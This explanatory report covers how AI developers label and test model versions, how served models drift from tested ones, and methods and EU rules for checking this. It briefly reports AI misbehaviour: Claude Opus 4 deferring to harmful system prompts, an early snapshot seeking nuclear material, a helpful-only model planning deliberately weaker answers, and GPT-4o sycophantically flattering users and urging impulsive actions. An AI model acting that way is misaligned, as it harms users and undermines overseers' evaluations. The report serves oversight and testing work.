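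Early testing also gives the developer time to act on the results. Anthropic's testers reported problems to the fine-tuning team throughout training, which is how the company fixed Claude Opus 4's deference to harmful system prompts. If it had tested only the finished model, it would have had to either delay the launch or release a model with a known fault.

It is probably best to test twice, with a full evaluation of an early snapshot and a shorter one of the release candidate. The shorter evaluation should repeat the tests that went badly the first time, plus a sample of those that went well, since later training can also make a model worse. Repeating only the failures would make the model look more improved than it is, because some of the bad scores will have been bad luck.

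### What the highest score can show

Developers that test many snapshots have to decide which scores to act on. Anthropic's approach with Claude Opus 4 was to pool the scores of every snapshot, and an invented set of results for Heron shows when this works. Suppose the developer tests three versions and releases the last:

| Version | Biology test | Hacking test | Complies with harmful requests |
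|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 62% | 41% | 96% |
| Early snapshot | 48% | 57% | 30% |
| Released model | 55% | 52% | 3% |
| Highest of the three | 62% | 57% | 96% |

If $s_i$ is the score of version $i$, and the released model is one of the versions tested, then

$$s_{\text{released}} \le \max_i s_i$$

This limit is useful for the two ability tests. No version scored both 62% and 57%, but safeguards strong enough for a model that did would also have been enough for the released model, and not much stronger than it needed. For compliance, the limit is equally valid but nearly useless, because it only establishes that the released model complies with at most 96% of harmful requests, when the true figure is 3%. Only testing the released model itself would produce the lower figure.

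The limit on ability holds only if the developer doesn't train the model further after the last test. It also covers only the effort that the testers put in, as the o3 scores show. Anthropic met the first condition by testing the release candidates along with the earlier snapshots.

Testing only the helpful-only version can understate a model's abilities, because a version trained never to refuse doesn't always perform best. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in OpenAI's system card for o1, an earlier reasoning model, the version with safety measures outscored the one without them on two chemistry and biology tests. Training the model never to refuse may have reduced its skill. Some reluctance can also remain after that training. When Anthropic asked the helpful-only Claude Opus 4 for detailed instructions for synthesising influenza, about 2% of its reasoning transcripts included plans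 to give a less detailed answer because of the potential harm.

Taking the highest score is cautious when a high score means danger, but on a leaderboard, where a high score helps promote the product, it makes the product look better than it is. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this kind of selective testing could spread to safety reports, where developers would be tempted to publish the lowest score.

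### STREAM's rule on model versions

STREAM is a proposed standard for what developers should publish about their tests of dangerous abilities. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Requirement 3(i) covers which versions of the model the developer tested. Parts A and B are the minimum, and full credit also requires parts C and D.

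The first version of STREAM applies only to benchmarks in chemistry and biology, but McCaslin and colleagues expect that it would be fairly easy to extend. Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4 are outside its formal scope, and they make a good trial of requirement 3(i) because the tested and released versions differed:

| Part | What the report must do | Anthropic's account of Apollo's tests |
|---|---|---|
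| A | Identify the tested versions that were identical to the deployed model, or make clear that none was | Met: Apollo had an early snapshot, and Anthropic had no results for the final model |
| B | If any tested version was not the deployed one, specify which versions had the full set of safeguards and which had fewer | Partly met: Anthropic had not yet fixed the deference problem, but it doesn't list what else was missing |
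| C | If the test left out the deployed model, estimate how its capability differs from that of a tested version | Loosely met: Anthropic gives an estimate in words, about behaviour rather than capability |
| D | Label the versions in each test clearly and consistently | Partly met: "early snapshot" has no date or identifier |

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing advice against deploying one of its own models, but its labels for the different versions are vague. Elsewhere in the card, it refers to its "earliest snapshots", "an early model checkpoint", "candidate models" and "an intermediate snapshot". A reader can't tell whether the version that Apollo tested was the one that tried to buy nuclear material, or whether it came before or after Anthropic restored the missing dataset.

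Developers could easily provide better labels. In STREAM's sample text, an invented developer calls its versions "Apex 2.7-pre" and "Apex 2.7-post", gives each a timestamp, and states that the second is identical to the one it released. A competitor could probably learn little from that. Partners also need these labels to match a test result to the model they have licensed, but the labels help only if customers can connect them to the identifiers they use, which was a problem with GPT-5.

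Part C is the weakest part of the requirement. It requires only an estimate of the difference, which can be a brief description in words, so a developer could get full credit without running the test on the model it released. That is reasonable for a minor update but too lenient when the early result was alarming. A stricter version could require developers to repeat any test that had led an evaluator to advise against deployment.

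Two of STREAM's other requirements would help to fill this gap. Under one, the developer must confirm whether the report includes the most concerning score obtained under any test condition, which would make it harder to leave out an alarming result. Under the other, the developer must state how much time it allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. If it allowed only two days, a reader can guess that it had little time to repeat tests.

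### Version reporting in recent system cards

Anthropic's more recent cards are clearer about versions. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. The two models have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic tested Mythos to measure what the underlying model can do and Fable to see what ordinary users would experience, and it notes which one each section covers. For an evaluation of online influence campaigns, it also reports a result that it labels as coming from a helpful-only version.

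The card is still ambiguous about safeguards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" when explaining the tests, but elsewhere describes Mythos as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable. Most likely, Anthropic ran its tests with all the filters off and gives vetted customers a version with some of them on. If so, the version customers use has the same weights as the tested one but different safeguards, and the shared name hides the difference. Part B of STREAM's requirement is meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

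The card is less specific about outside testers. Anthropic says it gives them different iterations of the model, with safety training, without it, or both. That policy is reasonable, but readers can't assume that the rule about final snapshots covers an outside result, so they have to look for the version in the account of each test. The scores for other companies' models raise a similar question. Anthropic took most of them from the developers' own publications or public leaderboards, so any mismatch there between the tested model and the released one carries over to the card.

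The arrangement hasn't changed much since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November models as, again, one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the new card's introductory section and the same section in earlier cards. That section of the September card contains the rule about final snapshots, so the rule probably still applies.

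Safeguards can also interfere with independent tests of a released model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when outside evaluators tried to test the earlier Claude Fable 5, classifiers screened every prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. Flagged prompts never reached the model, and depending on the setup, the evaluators got either a refusal or an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who didn't check the log could have credited Fable with answers from Opus.

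Such a score fairly measures the product, since customers would meet the same filters. It is too low as a measure of Fable's weights, at least on the topics the classifiers flag, so an evaluator should report how many answers came from each model. Some evaluators also held back their private test questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts for 30 days, which left fewer independent results to compare with Anthropic's own.

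OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 shows how a developer can openly report that it ran some tests on an earlier checkpoint of the model it released. The card lists which evaluations OpenAI ran on a nearly final checkpoint and which on the released one. The outside red-teaming and the tests of dangerous abilities were on the nearly final checkpoint. OpenAI argued that those results applied to the release because both checkpoints had the same base model and the later training had only improved how well o1 followed instructions and formats. Readers may not be convinced, since small amounts of training can easily change behaviour, but they know what OpenAI tested and what it assumed, so they can dispute a specific claim.

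One old card is no guide to what OpenAI discloses now, and even less to the practice of Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release. Anyone relying on one of their reports should check which model version and safeguards were tested for each result. Government testers of closed models can record the name of the version they received and the dates they tested it, but they usually have to rely on the developer to say how that version relates to the released model.

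## Whether the released model is the one being served

The served model is the version that answers a user's request, with whatever filters, prompts and settings are active at that moment. It can differ from the released model even when the developer tested exactly what it released. A government institute that tests a closed model can at least ask the developer which version it is testing, but someone using the model through office software usually can't.

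Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update if it materially affects what users get and the company doesn't publicly disclose it.

### How the served model drifts

The simplest way to change the model being served is to repoint an alias. DeepSeek has kept the name `deepseek-chat` available since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. A customer who tested the model in the first month and never changed their code would have ended up relying on a test of a model that had long since been replaced. DeepSeek published the changes, so a careful customer could have tracked them. Hosts repoint names too. Groq, which sells access to open models, automatically redirects requests for some older Llama identifiers to newer versions.

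A host can also compress the weights. Together AI tells customers which number format it uses for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Groq serves the same model without disclosing the format, so its customers can't tell whether they are getting a compressed copy.

A host sometimes keeps serving a model unchanged after its developer has retired it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days longer. For one of Cohere's models, the gap was about eleven months. An old version isn't necessarily worse, and a customer that has tested it may well prefer it.

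Changes to filters, system prompts and routing are the hardest to see. None of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall studied discloses in its API responses how it routed a request.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that went wrong. The company began rolling it out in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a changed system prompt, and the old weights again.

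The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the combined model before launch. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could have blocked the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the evaluation results and the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

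OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it didn't announce it proactively, and its release notes gave too little information about the changes. It published system cards describing its safety testing only for big new launches, but by its own count it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. By April 2025, the original card described a version of the model that was several updates old. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch.

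### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's case involved no new model. According to *Model output quality* (2025), a bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from August 5 to September 4, and the problem got worse in the last week. A second bug affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3.

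The company's technical report, as summarised by The Decoder, described three faults in all. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses more often than it should have. The causes were hard to find because the symptoms varied by platform and model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of hardware.

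Anthropic said that it never deliberately lowers quality because of demand. The evidence fits that claim, though outsiders have only Anthropic's word for it. The company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs and, according to The Decoder, admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems internally.

Choosing a fixed snapshot of Sonnet 4 would not have protected a customer, because the faults were in the infrastructure around the model. A duty to announce changes would have helped with GPT-4o, but Anthropic couldn't announce faults it didn't know about. Only regular tests of the live service could have caught them sooner.

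### Kimi on other companies' servers

Many companies host Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi models. In late 2025, Moonshot complained in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. It published a test that focuses on tool calls, the structured requests a model makes to run a search or edit a file. According to EvalScope, a testing toolkit, the test sends a host a fixed set of prompts and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API.

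In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results for November 15, 2025, every tool call from several hosts had the correct format, compared with 73% of those from Volcengine, a Chinese cloud service.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how this can happen without anyone touching the weights. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models. When an engineer first ran Kimi K2 on it, vLLM successfully parsed only 218 tool calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's API. The engineer found three causes:

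1. vLLM dropped a setting that marks where the assistant's turn begins, so Kimi often continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
2. It converted empty messages into a format that Kimi's prompt template couldn't handle, which put stray code into the prompt.
3. It threw away valid tool calls if their labels were slightly irregular.

After fixes, mostly to the template, 1,007 of 1,325 calls passed. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's API has a component that prevents these calls, but vLLM had no equivalent. So some of Kimi's reliability came from Moonshot's serving software, which a company doesn't get by downloading the weights.

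Moonshot AI released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company attributes many of the odd scores users had reported to wrong sampling settings, but it also found that differences between hosts and the official API remained "widespread". The six checks cover sampling settings, image handling, tool calls, coding, and long mathematical answers. The long answers can reveal compression errors that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

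Moonshot competes with the hosts it is grading and uses its own API as the standard, but it published most of the test, so a host can dispute its grade. None of the six checks measures refusals, which is a bigger limitation for safety. A host could pass all of them and still serve a Kimi that is more or less cautious than Moonshot's.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall asked how much of this an outsider could work out from public information. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, covers nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models, and the link between safety tests and versions. Most questions are worth one point and some are worth up to three, for a maximum score of 37. One person answered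 them using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence, including archived pages up to a year old.

The average score was 16.4, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Cohere's 22 was slightly better than OpenAI's score as a percentage, because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. The individual counts are more useful than the totals:

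| What an outsider could find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of how to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names a fixed, callable snapshot as the one tested | 1 of 9 |
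| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to check an API response against the evaluation of that version | 0 of 9 |

These companies publish a lot about safety, but they don't link it to the models they serve. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for example, gives detailed scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the company's API offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced which scores, so a customer who has pinned a snapshot can't match it to a result. OpenAI's usage policies don't help either, because they apply to the whole service rather than to a version.

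Anthropic is the only provider that named the snapshot it tested. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that evaluations used the final released snapshot, and the model has a fixed identifier. Abraham and Bucknall consider this only a partial answer, because some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal versions.

The zero in the last row needs careful interpretation because the paper describes that criterion in two ways. The scoring notes require that an outsider can connect the model in the API to a specific published evaluation, which Anthropic arguably comes close to meeting. The main analysis requires that an outsider can verify that the served weights, system prompt and filters are the ones tested. The identifier in an API response can't prove this, because the provider writes it. Ordinary documentation couldn't meet this stricter standard either,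 so the zero doesn't mean that all nine companies are equally opaque.

Another weakness is that the study relied on a single rater. Abraham and Bucknall had a co-author audit whether the evidence supported each score, but nobody scored the providers a second time, so it is unclear how often two people would agree. The paper also gives both three and four as the number of providers that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. A gap of a point or two between companies therefore means little. The zeros are more reliable, because a single counterexample would refute each one and the team searched for counterexamples. Meta's low score may partly reflect limited access, since its API was behind a waitlist for some of the study.

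The seven hosts were assessed on a shorter list of four criteria. Six (Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq and Replicate) met three, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the number format for each model. Replicate labels each deployment with a hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later call exactly the version it tested. Both practices are already in commercial use, so they are harder for other hosts to dismiss as impractical.

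The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score is not evidence that a company swapped the released model for another. Detecting a swap requires testing the service.

### Testing a service from outside

If a host claims to serve an open model and the office-software company has downloaded the same weights, the company can compare the served model with its own copy using only text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes the method.

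The company first chooses some prompts and collects several answers to each from the host and from its own copy, using the same settings for both. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 prompts, such as the start of a Wikipedia passage for the model to continue, with 10 answers per prompt from each source.

It then needs a statistic, a single number for how different the two sets are. Looking for identical answers is nearly useless, because a model rarely writes the same long passage twice. Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If $\bar{k}$ is the average count over many pairs, $H$ stands for the host's answers and $R$ for those of the reference copy, the statistic is

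$$D = \bar{k}_{HH} + \bar{k}_{RR} - 2\,\bar{k}_{HR}$$

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the host's answers should resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble each other, and $D$ will be close to zero. For example, if pairs from the same source match at 9 positions on average and mixed pairs match at 8, then $D = 9 + 9 - 16 = 2$.

To judge whether a $D$ of 2 is large, the company can compare it with the values that chance alone would produce. It can shuffle all the answers, split them into two random piles and recalculate $D$, perhaps a thousand times. If it will accept a 1% risk of accusing an honest host, it flags the host only when the real value is higher than 99% of the shuffled ones.

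A flag means that the two sources' outputs differ, but it doesn't show whether the cause is compression, a hidden prompt, extra training or a bug. A pass is also limited evidence, because in simulations with 10 answers per prompt, the test caught a typical compressed or watermarked copy only 77% of the time. It detected fine-tuning well, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

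In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine hosts that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They treated both full-precision and 16-bit weights as legitimate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, they should have expected at most about 0.3 false flags, and they got 11:

| Host | Llama services flagged |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 |
| Groq | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 1 |
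| Replicate | 1 |
| Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI | 0 |

Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each test cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test, and states that the team didn't share the work with any host before publishing it. The results are too old to help anyone choose a host now, but they show that differences were common and that most hosts hadn't disclosed them. Only Fireworks and Together had documented any change that would alter the answers.

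A host that wants to cheat can make detection much harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that this test did no better than chance if a host used an 8-bit copy for only a fifth of requests. A host could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the real model. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) avoids repeated prompts, which a host might notice. It sends each ordinary-looking prompt once and checks where the answer ranks among many from a local copy. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly.

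### Allowing for honest differences

All these tests compare a service with one reference setup, but an honest host may choose a different temperature (which controls how random the answers are), add a system prompt or switch off a reasoning mode. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of such choices on coding agents by running genuine copies of Qwen3.5-27B in nine legitimate configurations. When reasoning was off, three existing tests, including the two just described, rejected the honest service every time. Collecting more data makes this problem worse, because it strengthens the evidence for a difference that is real but innocent.

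A threshold loose enough to accept every honest host would also have accepted a model modified to remove its refusals. That model was one of three altered models that behaved more like the default than three honest configurations did.

Lu and colleagues instead list every permitted configuration in advance and reject a service only if none of them is consistent with all the evidence. With one batch of coding tasks, this cut the rate of false accusations for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.6% to 1.4%. The full method distinguished genuine services from substitutes almost perfectly on average, but it depends on a sensible list.

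*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for hosts that swap models on only some requests. The test scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. An honest change in settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the test adjusts for that shift and then counts the answers that still look out of place. Across 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. In 13 of 16 setups, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a host that replaced one answer in ten, using 200 requests. Two older tests, once adjusted to allow for the same honest variation, detected none of the replacements they were tried on. But the new test also detected none in one setup, where the substitute was an earlier Qwen release.

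These methods are a clear improvement for customers who want the model they paid for. They are less suited to checking a safety claim, because they do not count a new system prompt as a change to the model. Even a perfect result would show only that the weights match, so the office-software company would still have to measure refusals itself.

### When nobody outside has the weights

Most of these tests need a reference copy, and for a closed model such as Heron, only the developer and its chosen hosts have one. *API-TAIL* and the rank test can't run without the weights. Cai and colleagues consider the strongest software check to be a comparison of log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. That comparison also needs the weights, and some APIs don't return the scores.

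One of two partial substitutes is to use the developer's own API as the reference. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, does this by asking for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models give some answers more often than others, and the pattern differs from model to model. Bruckner measured 165 models for about $34 in total. At the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, both rates were 7.3%. In 10 of 34 cases, the answers from two hosts supposedly serving the same model differed more than would be expected from one model under this method.

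An error rate of 7.3% is fine for screening and too high for an accusation. If one service in twenty were really a substitute, about 60% of the flagged services would be honest:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.073}{0.95 \times 0.073 + 0.05 \times 0.927} \approx 0.60$$

The other substitute is to compare the model's answers over time. The office-software company can save a few hundred of Heron's answers on the day it finishes its own safety tests and repeat the same prompts every week. If the answers change, it would know to test again. A customer could have noticed an update like GPT-4o's this way, and perhaps some of Claude's faults, although a fault that affects few requests is easy to miss.

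Neither method shows whether the service runs the model described in Heron's system card. If the developer put the wrong version on its own API from the start, every later comparison would match. An outside evaluator had access to the tested snapshot, so it could keep a set of the snapshot's answers and compare them with the public service's answers after launch, if its contract allowed that.

Contracts are an obstacle to benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall found six providers whose terms might restrict it. Only Cohere bans it explicitly, while the other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses about competing uses. Together AI, which is open about number formats, also prohibits benchmarking. Anthropic has enforced a clause on competing products, cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

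A company has a fair interest in stopping rivals from using its model to build their own, but it can do that without banning measurement. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors, alongside rules on which changes should trigger disclosure. They suggest the safe harbour might cover only non-commercial work. That limit could exclude the office-software company, which has the most direct reason to check what it is buying. A partner should therefore negotiate the right to test and publish before it signs.

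### Hardware attestation

Some checks rely on the provider's cooperation. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an auditor prepares a secret statistical mark for each model, and the provider adds it to the reasoning summaries that users see. The auditor can later check a summary for the mark without access to the provider's systems. However, a valid mark shows only where the summary came from, so a different model could still have written the answer.

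Hardware attestation offers stronger evidence. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that the provider's other software can't alter. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there and signs it. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one published for the approved version. This could work for closed models, because a fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights. The customer no longer has to trust the provider's account of what it is running, but does have to trust the chip's maker.

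The measured cost is modest. Cai and colleagues served Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection:

| Measure | Requests at once | Without | With | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% fewer |
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% longer |

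Commercial services handle many requests at once, so the 2.9% is the more relevant figure for throughput. But the 2025 test used a small model on a single chip. A frontier model runs across many chips that must exchange data, so its overhead could be quite different. Purely mathematical proofs of correct computation avoid the need to trust the hardware, but they were far slower. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

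The larger burden is organisational. Providers need suitable hardware, and someone other than the provider has to be able to inspect the serving software, because its fingerprint is useless otherwise. The developer also has to publish the fingerprint of the version it tested. If the system prompt and filters run outside the protected area, the attestation doesn't cover them.

Attestation would catch a host that quietly compressed Heron or kept an old version under a new name. It would not have caught the faults vLLM had with Kimi, because the hardware would have correctly certified that an approved program was running, even if that program had a bug. An attested service would still need regular testing.

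## When a changed model needs new evaluation

Hardware attestation can reveal that the served model is no longer the one its developer tested. Someone then has to decide whether the change is large enough to require new evaluations. Repeating every evaluation after each edit to a system prompt would be excessive, but if nobody ever repeats them, Heron's system card will eventually describe a model that is no longer being served.

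A substantial modification is a change large enough that a law or company policy requires new documentation or evaluation. Some rules define this by the computing power used to make the change, and others by the system's new purpose or behavior. A few let the developer decide. The same fine-tuning run can therefore require a full evaluation under one rule without qualifying as a substantial modification under another.

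### The legal term fits products better than models

The EU's AI Act defines "substantial modification" for AI systems, meaning finished products, and uses the term for systems it classes as high-risk, such as hiring tools. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, sets out the definition. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee it in its original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

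A model can need new evaluation even if its weights haven't changed. Suppose a recruitment firm takes the office-software company's writing assistant and sells it as a tool for ranking job applicants. The new purpose probably makes it a high-risk system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the firm may then become the new provider, with a provider's duties.

Those duties have been postponed to December 2, 2027 for uses such as employment, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). Operators of systems already in service by then generally fall under the rules only if the design changes significantly afterwards. This spares companies from reassessing everything at once, but it also gives them a reason not to update an old system that needs it.

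Heron itself has no single intended purpose, so Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the definition doesn't apply directly to general-purpose models. The exception for foreseen changes is also hard to use, because Heron's developer would have to show in advance that a given amount of fine-tuning could not change the model's behaviour beyond a certain limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can show this and doubt that one will arrive soon. The fine-tuning experiments support their view, since changing only the random seed could move a model's refusal rate by many points.

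### The one-third test

For general-purpose models, the Commission uses a test based on compute, the number of calculations that go into training. It appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and applies to downstream modifiers, companies that change a general-purpose model first supplied by another. A modifier becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities behind such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.)

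The Commission's indicator of a significant change is

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

where each $C$ is an amount of training compute.

The guidelines aren't binding, the Commission intends to assess each case individually, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on the Act. A Commission FAQ is firmer, describing modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they pass one third, but it doesn't guarantee that a company at 30% won't be treated as a provider.

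A partner often doesn't know how much compute the original took. If it can't be expected to know and can't estimate the figure, the guidelines replace the relative threshold with a fixed one:

| Original model | Fallback threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | A third of 10²⁵ operations, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Any other general-purpose model | A third of 10²³ operations, about 3.3 × 10²² |

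Microsoft's framework uses the first of these figures for other companies' frontier models.

The fallback can be much stricter than the normal test. Suppose training Heron took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A partner that knows this can use up to 10²⁶ operations before it reaches one third, but the limit is 30 times lower if the partner doesn't know. A partner can therefore become a provider because the developer kept the figure secret, so it has good reason to ask for the figure before signing.

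Known figures also leave room for error, because the Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30%. If the two estimates are wrong in opposite directions, a reported ratio between about 18% and 62% could correspond to a true ratio above or below the threshold.

### What a new provider has to do

The Commission limits most of a modifier's duties to the modification. The modifier documents what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. Limiting the duties this way is fair, because a partner usually can't document training it never saw.

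The limit doesn't help much with frontier models. If the original model has systemic risk and the partner's change meets the test, the guidelines presume that the changed model has systemic risk too. The partner must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights. The FAQ's short account of modifiers' duties leaves this out, so a frontier partner that read only the FAQ would badly underestimate its duties.

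A partner can also become the provider without training anything. Under the guidelines, a developer normally places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model to a business there, including by copying it onto the customer's own machines. The developer's duties can therefore begin at the handover, before any product launch. If the handover happens outside the EU and the partner then launches in the EU, the developer is still the provider unless it clearly excluded the EU, in which case the partner becomes the provider.

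When a partner fine-tunes a model through an API, it is less clear who made the modification. The partner chooses the data, but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. The Commission decides case by case, and control of the weights may be an important factor. This could matter for services such as Nova Forge, where Amazon serves the customer's finished model.

### When the original developer keeps training

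The one-third test doesn't apply to Heron's own developer. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes anything the developer does to the model afterwards. That includes compressing, merging or distilling it, and any work another company does on the developer's behalf.

Under the draft EU guidelines, a developer's own change would have created a new model if it used more than a third of the original compute, according to MHC's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, confirms that the final threshold applies only to downstream companies.

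Heron's developer could double the model's total training compute after release and still have the same model in law, while a partner that added 40% would probably have a new one. But the developer already has continuing duties. It must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk throughout the lifecycle, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. A partner below the threshold has none of these duties for the model. The guidelines leave open which updates are important enough to need a fuller assessment.

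The EU's voluntary Code of Practice partly addresses when a changed model needs new evaluation. Companies that sign it promise to record relevant changes, "including in relation to updated versions of the same model" (quoted in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025). The Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, covers models with systemic risk. A signatory must update its report to the Commission when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for example after further post-training, access to new tools or an increase in computing power per answer. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

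That is a better trigger for retesting than compute, because it depends on whether the old argument still holds. But it leaves the first judgement to the company and covers only systemic risks. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update might not have triggered new tests.

Treating every update as part of the same model also affects when the law applies. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines apply this deadline to each model's entire lifecycle. A developer can apparently keep updating an old model until the 2027 deadline without losing the extra time.

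For newer models, the Commission can already enforce the rules. Its powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

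### Composer 2 and a much smaller fine-tune

The European Commission expected few modifications to pass the test when it wrote the guidelines. Composer 2 looks like one that would. If Kimi K2.5 supplied about a quarter of its compute, as Cursor's Lee Robinson said, Cursor added the other three quarters:

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \frac{0.75}{0.25} = 3 = 9 \times \frac{1}{3}$$

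Cursor's training would have used three times the base's compute, which is nine times the threshold.

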